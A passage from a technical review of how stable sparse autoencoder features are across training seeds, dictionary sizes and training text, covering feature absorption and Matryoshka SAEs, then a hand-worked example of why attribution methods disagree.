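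The overlap between seeds also depended on the layer and on how Paulo and Belrose trained the SAEs. It was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. It fell when they increased the number of latents or the number $k$ of latents active at once, and it rose with longer training. They use the effect of longer training to argue against feature absorption as a cause of the differences between seeds. In feature absorption, a specific latent, such as one for "lion", stops a general latent for words starting with L from firing. Absorption gets worse with longer training, but the overlap improves.

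All these runs processed the text in the same order, as did the runs in the other seed comparisons on GPT-2 and Pythia-70m described below. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, by Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), notes that sharing an order probably makes latents easier to match. Fully independent runs might agree less.

### Unmatched latents that people can interpret

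To check whether latents without a counterpart were noise, Paulo and Belrose had a language model explain each latent from 40 text samples. The model then used the explanation to predict which of 200 new sequences would activate the latent. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.72.

Latents that reappeared in more runs had higher-scoring explanations on average, but many latents found in only one run also had good explanations. One latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague explanation about short character strings. Paulo and Belrose chose such examples because the explanation was good in one run and poor in the other, so they show that interpretable latents can be missing from a run, but not how often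 this happens.

A good explanation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because SAEs trained on a random network can produce high-scoring latents too. But if the citation latent does describe something in Pythia, a researcher who had trained only the second SAE would have had no latent for it.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

If a latent from one run is missing from a second, those two runs can't show whether it reappears half the time or hardly ever. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability that each latent reappears by training 96 TopK SAEs on the same activations. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token. The activations came from layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to.

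One run serves as the anchor. Let $d_i$ be the decoder vector of latent $i$ in the anchor and $d_j^{(r)}$ the decoder vector of latent $j$ in run $r$. The estimated reappearance probability is the share of the $N = 95$ other runs that contain a close match:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{r=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(r)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big].$$

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Since the seeds are independent, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of $\hat{p}_i$ is $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/95}$, at most about 0.05. The method matches features by nearest neighbour, using only their decoder vectors. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated it with one-to-one matching, both rules matched 97.8% of the features that either rule matched.

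They call a feature stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In the main setting, 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. (A second table in the paper gives 45% and 8% for the same model, layer and dictionary size, without explaining the difference.) The distribution has a large peak near 1 and a small one near 0, as the nine Pythia runs suggested, but more than a third of the features are neither stable nor unstable by these definitions.

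The mean of $\hat{p}_i$ was about 0.75. This is also the expected share of an anchor's features that have a match in one other run, so it is the closest equivalent to the 42% on Pythia. The change of model does not explain the whole gap. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 7 of a version of Pythia 160M and found that 9.6% of features were unstable, whereas Paulo and Belrose, using the same number of latents, found that 35% appeared in only one of nine runs. Paulo and Belrose's stricter matching rule, which also compares encoder vectors, may explain part of this difference, as may the value of $k$ or where in the network the activations came from. The unstable share also varied with depth, falling on GPT-2 from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10.

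Unstable features tended to concern the spelling of words. Among features with reasonably accurate explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. A typical unstable feature fired on words beginning with "Tor", and a typical stable one fired on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 classified 100 features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

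Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much the features matter by setting some of them to zero, which they call masking. They masked either $N$ random stable features or $4N$ random unstable ones. They used more unstable features to compensate for how rarely these fire, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable features. Together, the masked unstable features fired about 1.6 times as often as the masked stable ones, so their rarity cannot explain a smaller effect.

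The first outcome was explained variance,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|a - \hat{a}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|a - \bar{a}\|^2},$$

where $a$ is the original activation vector, $\hat{a}$ its reconstruction and $\bar{a}$ the average activation. For the second, they put the reconstruction back into GPT-2 in place of the original activations and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Masking unstable features changed both outcomes only slightly, while masking far fewer stable features did much more damage. The pattern held when they rescaled each masked reconstruction to its original length, so the loss of length alone was not responsible.

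This is good evidence that an average unstable feature contributes little to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions on ordinary text. It is much weaker evidence about any particular feature, because one that fires on only a few tokens in a million could matter a great deal on those tokens and barely change the average.

### Average similarity and activation frequency

*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, by Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), reaches a more hopeful conclusion with a different measure. The pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC, is the average absolute cosine similarity after the best one-to-one matching. For two dictionaries of $m$ decoder vectors,

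$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big|\cos\big(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)}\big)\big|,$$

where $\pi$ runs over all ways of pairing the vectors. A score of 1 means that the two runs learned the same directions, and there is no threshold.

Song and colleagues trained seven types of SAE on 500 million tokens, using three seeds for Pythia 160M and two for Google's larger Gemma 2 2B. For each type, they tried several sparsity settings and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. Gated SAEs use a separate gate to decide whether a latent is active, and BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest values across a batch of tokens instead of for each token. Five of the types scored as follows.

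| SAE type | Pythia 160M, layer 8 (16,384 latents) | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 (65,536 latents) |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard ReLU | 0.47 | 0.57 |

TopK had the highest average on both models, about 0.80. Many pairs can still match poorly when the average is this high. In a TopK comparison on Pythia, 2,743 of 16,383 matched pairs (17%) had a similarity below 0.58.

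Song and colleagues tested whether latents with similar vectors also have similar meanings by having GPT-4.1 explain both latents in a pair and rate the likeness of the two explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with similarities above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. The ratings cover only 20 pairs in each range, but a more direct check by Lim and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m, a smaller model than Pythia 160M, and found that the activations of stable features and their best matches in another run had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best matches. A match on decoder vectors therefore usually means that the two latents respond to the same tokens.

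Song and colleagues also report that features which fire often are more consistent across runs:

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

Mean similarity rises from 0.514 to 0.964, but the two end groups together contain only 160 features, about 1% of the total. The means for the other groups range from 0.742 to 0.888, a difference smaller than the standard deviation within each group (0.16 to 0.30). Frequency is therefore a weak guide to whether a given feature will reappear.

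In other experiments, how often a latent fires partly predicted whether it recurred across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent latents had counterparts in all eight other runs and the least frequent had none, but many unmatched latents fired more often than the fully matched ones. Lim and colleagues scored each predictor by the probability that it ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one, so guessing gives 0.5. Activation frequency scored 0.61. Neighbor crowding, the average similarity between a latent's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbors in the same SAE, scored 0.82, and six such statistics together scored 0.87.

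Features in crowded regions reappeared more often across runs. This surprised the researchers, who had expected every run to find the isolated directions and runs to differ more in crowded regions. They suggest that crowded regions correspond to important concepts that attract latents in every run, but this is a guess. Even if it is wrong, someone with a single SAE can use crowding to estimate which features would reappear with a different seed.

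### Whether TopK makes features less stable

For the choice of SAE type, the studies give opposite advice. Paulo and Belrose compared types on GPT-2 and found more overlap for ReLU and Gated SAEs than for TopK, even at the same sparsity. Earlier papers, among them the one by Leask and colleagues, had found over 90% of latents shared between seeds for smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same advantage for ReLU at layer 7 of that model:

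| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Song and colleagues put TopK first and standard ReLU last, on both of their models.

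An average and a threshold can rank the same SAEs differently. If every latent in one pair of runs has a similarity of 0.65, the average is 0.65 and the share above 0.7 is zero. If 60% of the latents in another pair have a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.05, the average is lower, at 0.59, but the share is 60%. The choice of measure cannot fully explain the difference between the two studies' results, though. With a PW-MCC of 0.47, at most 68% of latents can reach 0.7, even if all the others score zero. On GPT-2, 81% of ReLU features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, so an average pair of runs must share at least 77%, which means the ReLU SAEs in the two studies did differ. Gerasimov and colleagues also varied the threshold, and ReLU remained the most stable type at every threshold they tried.

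**Dead latents.** A latent that never fires gets almost no training signal, so its vector stays close to its random starting point, matches nothing in another run, and pulls PW-MCC towards zero. Song and colleagues found many dead or very rare latents in their standard ReLU SAEs on Pythia, and the similarities for those SAEs peaked at zero. Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 must have had hardly any dead latents, because these would have counted as unstable and only 0.3% of features did. This may be because they trained with an extra loss term that revives dead latents.

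This fits the numbers well, but the two studies being compared also differ in other ways. Song and colleagues show how much each frequency range contributes to PW-MCC, but they don't give a score for live latents alone. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) filters out latents whose own encoder and decoder vectors have a similarity of 0.1 or less. Applying this filter to the ReLU SAEs on Pythia would show how far they fall behind TopK once the dead latents are removed. Someone choosing an SAE to train might still prefer the unfiltered score, since dead latents are wasted capacity.

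Song and colleagues picked the most consistent setting for each SAE type, so the types ended up with different sparsity. On Pythia, the best TopK SAE had the smallest $k$ they tried, 20, and the best standard SAE had the largest sparsity penalty. Either type might have scored higher outside the range tested. A small $k$ does help TopK, as the GPT-2 table shows. Lim and colleagues confirmed this on Pythia-70m, where 64% of features were stable at $k = 64$, 56% at 128 and 3% at 256. At $k = 256$, half the activation dimension, most latents had stopped firing, but even among those still firing, only about 16% were stable. On GPT-2, though, even the less stable ReLU setting was more stable than the sparsest TopK setting, 76.4% to 61.9%. Gerasimov and colleagues did not go as low as $k = 20$.

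**Explained variance.** Gerasimov and colleagues note that ReLU SAEs reconstruct less of the activations than TopK SAEs with a similar number of active latents, and describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. The trade-off explains only part of ReLU's advantage in stability, which shrinks but doesn't vanish when the reconstructions are equally good. ReLU with 91 active latents and TopK with 32 have nearly equal explained variance, 0.856 and 0.862, and ReLU has far fewer unstable features. But ReLU needs almost three times as many active latents to reach that level, which leaves more for people to read. JumpReLU matches TopK with $k = 80$ in explained variance and has a third as many unstable features, so a more stable SAE does not have to reconstruct worse.

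Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK may be less stable because a tiny change in a latent's value can drop it out of the top $k$ and switch it off. They did not test this explanation. JumpReLU also switches latents off abruptly when they fall below its threshold, yet it had fewer unstable features than TopK on GPT-2, so an abrupt switch-off alone does not seem to be enough to cause the instability.

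Both comparisons that favour ReLU SAEs used GPT-2, while both that favour TopK SAEs used other models. JumpReLU SAEs scored 0.49 on Pythia and 0.74 on Gemma, so the ranking of SAE types can change between settings, although the layer and dictionary size also changed. Gerasimov and colleagues studied Pythia and Gemma 2, but only with TopK SAEs. No experiment in the three papers scores ReLU and TopK SAEs on the same model by both measures.

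Dead latents are the best-supported explanation so far. Of the explanations nobody has isolated, a difference between models is the most important. Until someone isolates it, it isn't safe to conclude as a general rule either that TopK is unstable or that it is the most consistent.

### A useful decomposition or a fault in training

Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations and not a universal list of what the model uses. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that close to 60% of learned features could depend on the seed. Song and colleagues reply that a decomposition is more useful for science when its parts are stable, and that the right architecture and training can avoid much of the instability. They also prove that TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary under certain ideal conditions, though they accept that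 nobody can verify all of these conditions on a real language model.

The evidence that more training can reduce disagreement between seeds is strongest for SAEs that have seen little data. Song and colleagues found that consistency rose during training for every SAE type they tested, and it was still rising for BatchTopK at the end. Among the features that Lim and colleagues could classify as stable or unstable on Pythia-70m, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of data instead of the seed, comparing BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million, although reconstruction quality was already close to the reference with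 these smaller amounts of data. A researcher who stops training when reconstruction error levels off may therefore stop long before the features are stable.

Even very long training with the standard TopK recipe can leave some features unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data for their main GPT-2 setting from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off near 8%, while the share of stable features kept rising slowly. This plateau was observed in one model, at one layer and with one type of SAE. ReLU SAEs trained on the same activations had almost no unstable features.

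The unstable features may not be noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these features lie in much the same low-dimensional region across runs, and they suggest that each run learns different directions within it. *PhysSAE* (2026) gives a similar interpretation of SAEs trained on networks that solve differential equations. Matched latents had an average similarity of only about 0.35, and the paper describes the runs as different but equally valid decompositions. But two dictionaries with the same reconstruction error may not be equally valid, because one could follow the network's computation more closely.

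Better agreement between runs would not settle the question in favour of Song and colleagues either, because runs can easily agree for the wrong reason. For example, the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every SAE from the same seed. Other researchers had matched features across neighbouring layers with these SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose think the matches probably depended on the shared starting weights. Song and colleagues warn that a highly consistent dictionary can still yield unfaithful explanations.

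On present evidence, a single run of a TopK SAE, the type used in most of these experiments, does not produce one complete list of features, but the dictionaries are far from arbitrary. On GPT-2, about half of the features appeared in nearly every run, and those features account for most of the reconstruction. A researcher who wants to steer a model or describe its common behaviour can rely on them after identifying them by training a few more seeds or using a predictor like that of Lim and colleagues.

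Safety audits are harder, because the behaviour of interest may be rare. An auditor who finds no latent for a rare behaviour in one SAE cannot conclude that the model lacks that behaviour, since an SAE trained from another seed might contain such a latent. Song and colleagues also warn that researchers who favour consistent features may overlook those for minority groups or less common languages.

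## Sparse autoencoders of different dictionary sizes

An auditor who finds no latent for a rare behaviour could train a larger SAE instead of trying another seed. A larger dictionary has room for more concepts, but it also changes how the SAE represents the common ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports this in SAEs trained on a one-layer language model. An SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a code that writes binary data as letters and digits. One with 4,096 latents had three, and one with 16,384 had many more, an effect known as feature splitting.

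The three base64 latents together covered roughly the same text as the single one. One fired mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on strings that decode to readable text. The digit latent gave much less weight to digits as the next token, because the tokenizer would already have joined neighbouring digits into one token. So at least part of the split corresponded to a difference in what the model predicts.

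The conjecture about "true features" comes from the same paper. Bricken and colleagues thought that smaller SAEs represent the same things as the ideal set, but less specifically. If so, small and large SAEs differ only in their level of detail. But in their results, features merged as well as split when the dictionary grew, so the coarse and fine features did not form a simple tree.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

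Leask and colleagues tested whether larger SAEs merely refine the contents of smaller ones. They used eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small and two on Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Their method, SAE stitching, relies on the fact that a reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent, so a researcher can move latents from one SAE to another:

$$\hat{a} = b + \sum_{i \in L_0} z_i d_i + \sum_{j \in L_1} z'_j d'_j.$$

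Here $L_0$ is the set of latents kept from the smaller SAE, $L_1$ is the set taken from the larger one, and $b$ is a weighted average of their decoder biases, which are nearly identical. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find its highest decoder similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE. Below the threshold, the latent is "novel". Above it, the latent is a "reconstruction latent".
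2. Add the novel latents to the smaller SAE one by one.
3. Link every remaining latent in the larger SAE to all the latents in the smaller SAE that exceed the threshold. Then take each linked group in turn, remove its members from the smaller SAE and insert those from the larger one.

The threshold has some experimental support. When Leask and colleagues inserted single latents from the 1,536-latent GPT-2 SAE into the 768-latent one, those with similarities below 0.7 tended to reduce the reconstruction error. More similar latents tended to increase it, because the stitched SAE counted the same information twice. On Gemma 2, the dividing point was a similarity of about 0.4.

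Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 (43%) were novel, meaning they had no match in the smaller one. Between two GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, only about 6% of latents lacked a match. Part of this gap comes from the difference in dictionary size, since doubling the dictionary would leave half of the larger SAE's latents unmatched if each latent in the smaller SAE had exactly one counterpart. The other 879 latents in the larger SAE did have matches, but the smaller SAE has only 768 latents, so some of those must have matched more than one.

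One novel latent fired on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had similarities of only about 0.3. On text where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.589, compared with 0.293 for the larger SAE. The same pattern held on average across all 657 novel latents. Adding all of them to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. The 1,536-latent SAE's error was 18% lower than the smaller SAE's original error, so novel latents account for about half of the improvement.

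This is good evidence that the smaller SAE was missing information rather than just describing it coarsely. Reconstruction error was still falling at 98,304 latents, so there is no sign that even the largest SAE was complete.

Swapping in the reconstruction latents almost always reduced the number of active latents. The effect on accuracy is less clear, because the paper's main text reports an average improvement but an appendix reports a general increase in error.

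### Why a larger dictionary can combine features

Some reconstruction latents closely resembled several latents in the smaller SAE. Splitting alone would not produce this pattern, but combining would.

Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose the colours and shapes have orthogonal unit directions, and a blue square produces the activation $c_{\text{blue}} + s_{\text{square}}$. A small SAE can use six latents, one per colour and one per shape. A larger SAE can use nine, one per combination, with directions such as $(c_{\text{blue}} + s_{\text{square}})/\sqrt{2}$.

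| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents per input | 2 | 1 |
| Activation values | 1 and 1 | $\sqrt{2}$ |
| L1 penalty | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every input perfectly, but the nine-latent dictionary has the lower loss, by $\lambda(2 - \sqrt{2})$. A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ can rebuild the inputs only with the nine-latent dictionary. The underlying features are the six colours and shapes, and the larger SAE has no latent for any of them. This is a problem for the conjecture about true features, because adding latents can move an SAE away from the features that the network uses.

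The example also shows a weakness in the threshold. A latent for "blue square" has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, to both "blue" and "square", so it would narrowly count as familiar. A latent that combined three equal parts would have a similarity of 0.58 to each and would count as novel, even though it contained nothing new. Some of the 657 novel latents may be such combinations, but they can't all be, because adding a combination to an SAE that already has its parts should increase the error, and adding the novel latents reduced it.

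### Breaking latents into parts

If latents in large SAEs are combinations, it should be possible to take them apart. Leask and colleagues did this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder vectors of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. They trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 "meta-latents" on a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. An average of four meta-latents were active for each decoder vector.

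A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

To test the decompositions, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. However, the wrong options were random latents, and unrelated topics such as Einstein and rugby are easy to tell apart. The test would have been harder if the options had included Einstein and other German scientists.

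Many meta-latents pointed in nearly the same direction as latents in an ordinary SAE about the same size as the meta-SAE. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with its closest match from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE became only slightly less accurate. Latents in the large SAE are therefore approximately sums of latents that a small SAE finds.

The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, and the other 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other German physicists. The decomposition also doesn't show that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from these parts. Bricken and colleagues suggest that features with similar effects on a model's output tend to have similar directions. If so, a separate Einstein feature could overlap with the feature for scientists without being made from it. The meta-SAE results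 are strong evidence against treating every latent as atomic, but they don't establish what the atomic units are.

### Feature absorption

An SAE needs extra latents to combine independent features, but a related distortion can occur even when it has exactly the right number. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in a Gemma 2 SAE that seemed to fire on tokens starting with S. It did not fire on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead.

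This is feature absorption, which arises when one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". An SAE with a separate latent for each would need both to be active on "short". The SAE can instead add the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and leave the general latent inactive on that word. The reconstruction stays the same and one fewer latent is active, as with the blue square.

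Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second feature could occur only with the first, the latent for the first feature stopped firing on inputs that contained both, and the latent for the second represented a mixture of both. The other two features, which were still independent, were unaffected.

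In Gemma 2, the researchers also checked which latent the model relied on to name the first letter of "short". Zeroing the "short" latent hurt the model's answer far more than zeroing any other latent, but it had no significant effect if they first removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent. The model was therefore using letter information that had moved into the "short" latent.

Absorption is worse for interpretation than ordinary splitting. When the same study found separate latents for words starting with an uppercase L and a lowercase l, anyone who found both could recover the general concept. With absorption, the label "starts with S" is right on nearly every example but fails on exceptions that are hard to predict. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in larger and sparser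 SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates the rate because it ignores cases where the general latent fires weakly or several latents share the missing information.

### Changing what training rewards

If the sparsity penalty causes these distortions, a different training objective might prevent them. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several nested dictionaries at once. Their loss adds up the reconstruction errors at a series of sizes $\mathcal{M}$:

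$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|a - \hat{a}_m\|^2,$$

where $\hat{a}_m$ uses only the first $m$ latents. The SAE for Gemma 2 2B had 65,536 latents, and the first 2,048 also had to reconstruct the activations without help from the rest.

An example from a small model trained on children's stories shows why this helps. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl" and female names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate "Lily" latent had absorbed that case. In a Matryoshka SAE, the smaller dictionaries can't use a "Lily" latent that comes late in the list, so their reconstructions get worse unless the general latent fires on "Lily".

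On Gemma 2, with an average of 40 active latents per token, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs had slightly worse reconstruction and took about 50% longer to train. But on most of the tests, they stayed as good or improved as the dictionary grew, while other types often got worse. Researchers choose the nested sizes, so they partly decide the levels of detail. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also cautions that nesting does not guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity settings.

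Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, keep a single dictionary and add a penalty on pairs of latents with similar directions:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \rho_i^2 \big( \|Z_i\| + \|Z_{j(i)}\| \big).$$

Latent $j(i)$ is the nearest neighbour of latent $i$, and $\rho_i$ is their cosine similarity, or zero if the similarity is negative. $Z_i$ lists the activations of latent $i$ across a batch of inputs, and $\|Z_i\|$ is the square root of the sum of their squares.

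Suppose a batch has 100 tokens that start with S, four of which are "short", and every feature has strength 1. With separate latents, the total L1 penalty is $100 + 4 = 104$. With absorption, it falls to $96 + 4\sqrt{2}$, or 101.7, so ordinary training favours absorption. The sum of the two norms, however, rises from $\sqrt{100} + \sqrt{4} = 12$ to $\sqrt{96} + \sqrt{8} = 12.6$. The factor $\rho_i^2$ widens the difference, because it is zero for separate latents at right angles.

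This reversal occurs only if the general feature is strong enough on the inputs where it occurs alone. Jin and colleagues found that this condition held for 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs in their trained SAEs. On Gemma 2, the penalty reduced absorption and splitting without harming reconstruction, though Matryoshka SAEs had even less of both. The researchers warn that the penalty may also suppress distinct features with similar directions.

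The "consistency" in the method's full name refers to using the same latent for a concept across inputs, not across training runs. Five runs with different seeds had similar absorption rates, but SAEs with the same absorption rate can contain different latents.

### Changing the training text

Changing the text used to train an SAE can alter its latents more than changing the seed does. In informal experiments with TopK SAEs of 12,288 latents on GPT-2 Small, about 55% of latents had a match after a change of seed, but only 6% to 29% had one after a change of dataset. The lowest figures came from comparisons with a collection of simple children's stories. When dictionary size varied, about 89% of the latents in a 3,072-latent SAE had a match in the 12,288-latent SAE, but only 26% of the larger SAE's latents had a match in the smaller one. That 26% is close to the maximum that one-to-one matching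 would allow.

GPT-2 was the same in all these comparisons, so the differences between datasets do not mean that its features differed. An SAE can learn only from the activations its training text produces, so one trained on children's stories has no court citations to learn from. SAEs trained on one dataset still reconstructed activations from the others reasonably well, so different lists of latents can cover much of the same activity. These results come from one small model and a loose matching rule, and the exact percentages could change with either.

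For an auditor, the choice of training text may matter as much as dictionary size. If the text never triggers a behaviour, adding latents to the SAE will not help the auditor find it.

### Different detail or contradiction

Dictionaries of different sizes can contain different latents without contradicting each other. The base64 latents can all be accurate, just as "bird" and "sparrow" can both describe the same animal. Most of a small SAE's latents reappear in a larger one, which also fits this interpretation, and the larger SAE's novel latents add things missing from the small one.

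Labels can still conflict. In the model trained on children's stories, a researcher would infer from the 300-latent SAE that "Lily" counts as a female word, but would wrongly infer the opposite from the general latent alone in the larger, 1,000-latent SAE. The two reconstructions may agree even so, because the "Lily" latent can contain the female direction. An experiment on the model can settle such a conflict, as the test with "short" did.

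Combined latents are harder to judge. The six-latent and nine-latent dictionaries describe the same coloured shapes equally well, so reconstruction error cannot distinguish them, and sparsity favours the wrong one. They conflict only if someone claims that both list the network's basic units. To test that claim, a researcher would have to change only the colour direction and see whether the network's later computations treat it separately from shape.

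Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a canonical set of features and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. When they used single latents to classify text, for example by sentiment or language, the best dictionary size varied by dataset. They also found that removing concepts from classifiers generally worked less well with larger dictionaries.

Bricken and colleagues suggest that a feature may lack a close match in a run with a different seed because the two dictionaries split concepts differently. A larger dictionary offers more ways to split concepts, which would fit the lower overlap between seeds in larger SAEs. But not every mismatch is a harmless difference in splitting, because a latent with an absorbed exception misrepresents the model even if another run has the same exception.

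## Mathematical reasons why attribution methods disagree

It is hard to tell whether two attributions for a trained network conflict because one is wrong or because they measure different things, but we can trace every difference to its source when the function is small enough to work out by hand.

### One function worked by hand

Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2 + x_1$ at the input $(3, 1)$, where the output is $3 + 3 = 6$. The gradient needs only the two slopes at that point:

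$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} = x_2 + 1 = 2, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2} = x_1 = 3.$$

It ranks $x_2$ first. Gradient times input multiplies these slopes by 3 and 1, which gives $(6, 3)$ and puts $x_1$ first.

Occlusion to zero gives $(6, 3)$ as well:

$$f(3,1) - f(0,1) = 6 - 0 = 6, \qquad f(3,1) - f(3,0) = 6 - 3 = 3.$$

The two methods match because $f$ is linear in each variable when the other is held fixed, so the slope at $(3, 1)$ exactly predicts how much $f$ changes when one variable is set to zero.

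Integrated gradients with a zero baseline follows the path $(3\alpha, \alpha)$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1:

$$3\int_0^1 (\alpha + 1)\, d\alpha = 4.5, \qquad 1\int_0^1 3\alpha \, d\alpha = 1.5.$$

The Shapley value averages each variable's contribution over the two orders in which the variables can be added. If $x_1$ is added first, the output rises from 0 to 3, and $x_2$ then raises it to 6, so each variable gets 3. If $x_2$ is added first, the output stays at 0 and $x_1$ then raises it to 6, so $x_1$ gets 6 and $x_2$ gets 0. The averages are again 4.5 for $x_1$ and 1.5 for $x_2$.

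The practitioners Krishna and colleagues interviewed would hardly consider $(6, 3)$ and $(4.5, 1.5)$ a disagreement, because the two differ only in their values, not in their order or signs.

Moving the baseline to $(2, 0)$ does change the order. The output there is 2, which leaves a rise of 4 to explain. Integrated gradients now follows the path $(2 + \alpha, \alpha)$:

$$1\int_0^1 (\alpha + 1)\, d\alpha = 1.5, \qquad 1\int_0^1 (2 + \alpha)\, d\alpha = 2.5.$$

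The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over both orders in which the inputs can be added. If $x_1$ is added first, the output goes from 2 to 3 to 6, so $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 3. If $x_2$ is added first, the output goes from 2 to 4 to 6, so each gets 2. The averages are 1.5 for $x_1$ and 2.5 for $x_2$.

| Method | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
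| Gradient times input | 6, 3 | not defined |
| Occlusion | 6, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| Shapley value | 4.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 2.5 |

The table shows three causes of disagreement. First, the gradient measures an effect per unit of change, while the other methods measure a contribution to the output. Second, changing the baseline changes what the input is compared with, which can reverse a single method's ranking. Third, occlusion and the Shapley value differ even with the same baseline because they divide the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ differently.

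### Separating single effects from interactions

To see how each method divides the interaction, one has to isolate it. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, do this with functional decomposition, which writes a model as a sum with one term for every set $u$ of input features:

$$f(x) = \sum_{u} h_u(x).$$

A term for a single input feature is its separate effect, and a term for two or more is an interaction. With two input features and a baseline $x'$, the terms are

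$$h_\emptyset = f(x'), \quad h_1 = f(x_1, x_2') - h_\emptyset, \quad h_2 = f(x_1', x_2) - h_\emptyset, \quad h_{12} = f(x) - h_1 - h_2 - h_\emptyset.$$

In the example they come to:

| Baseline | $h_\emptyset$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_{12}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
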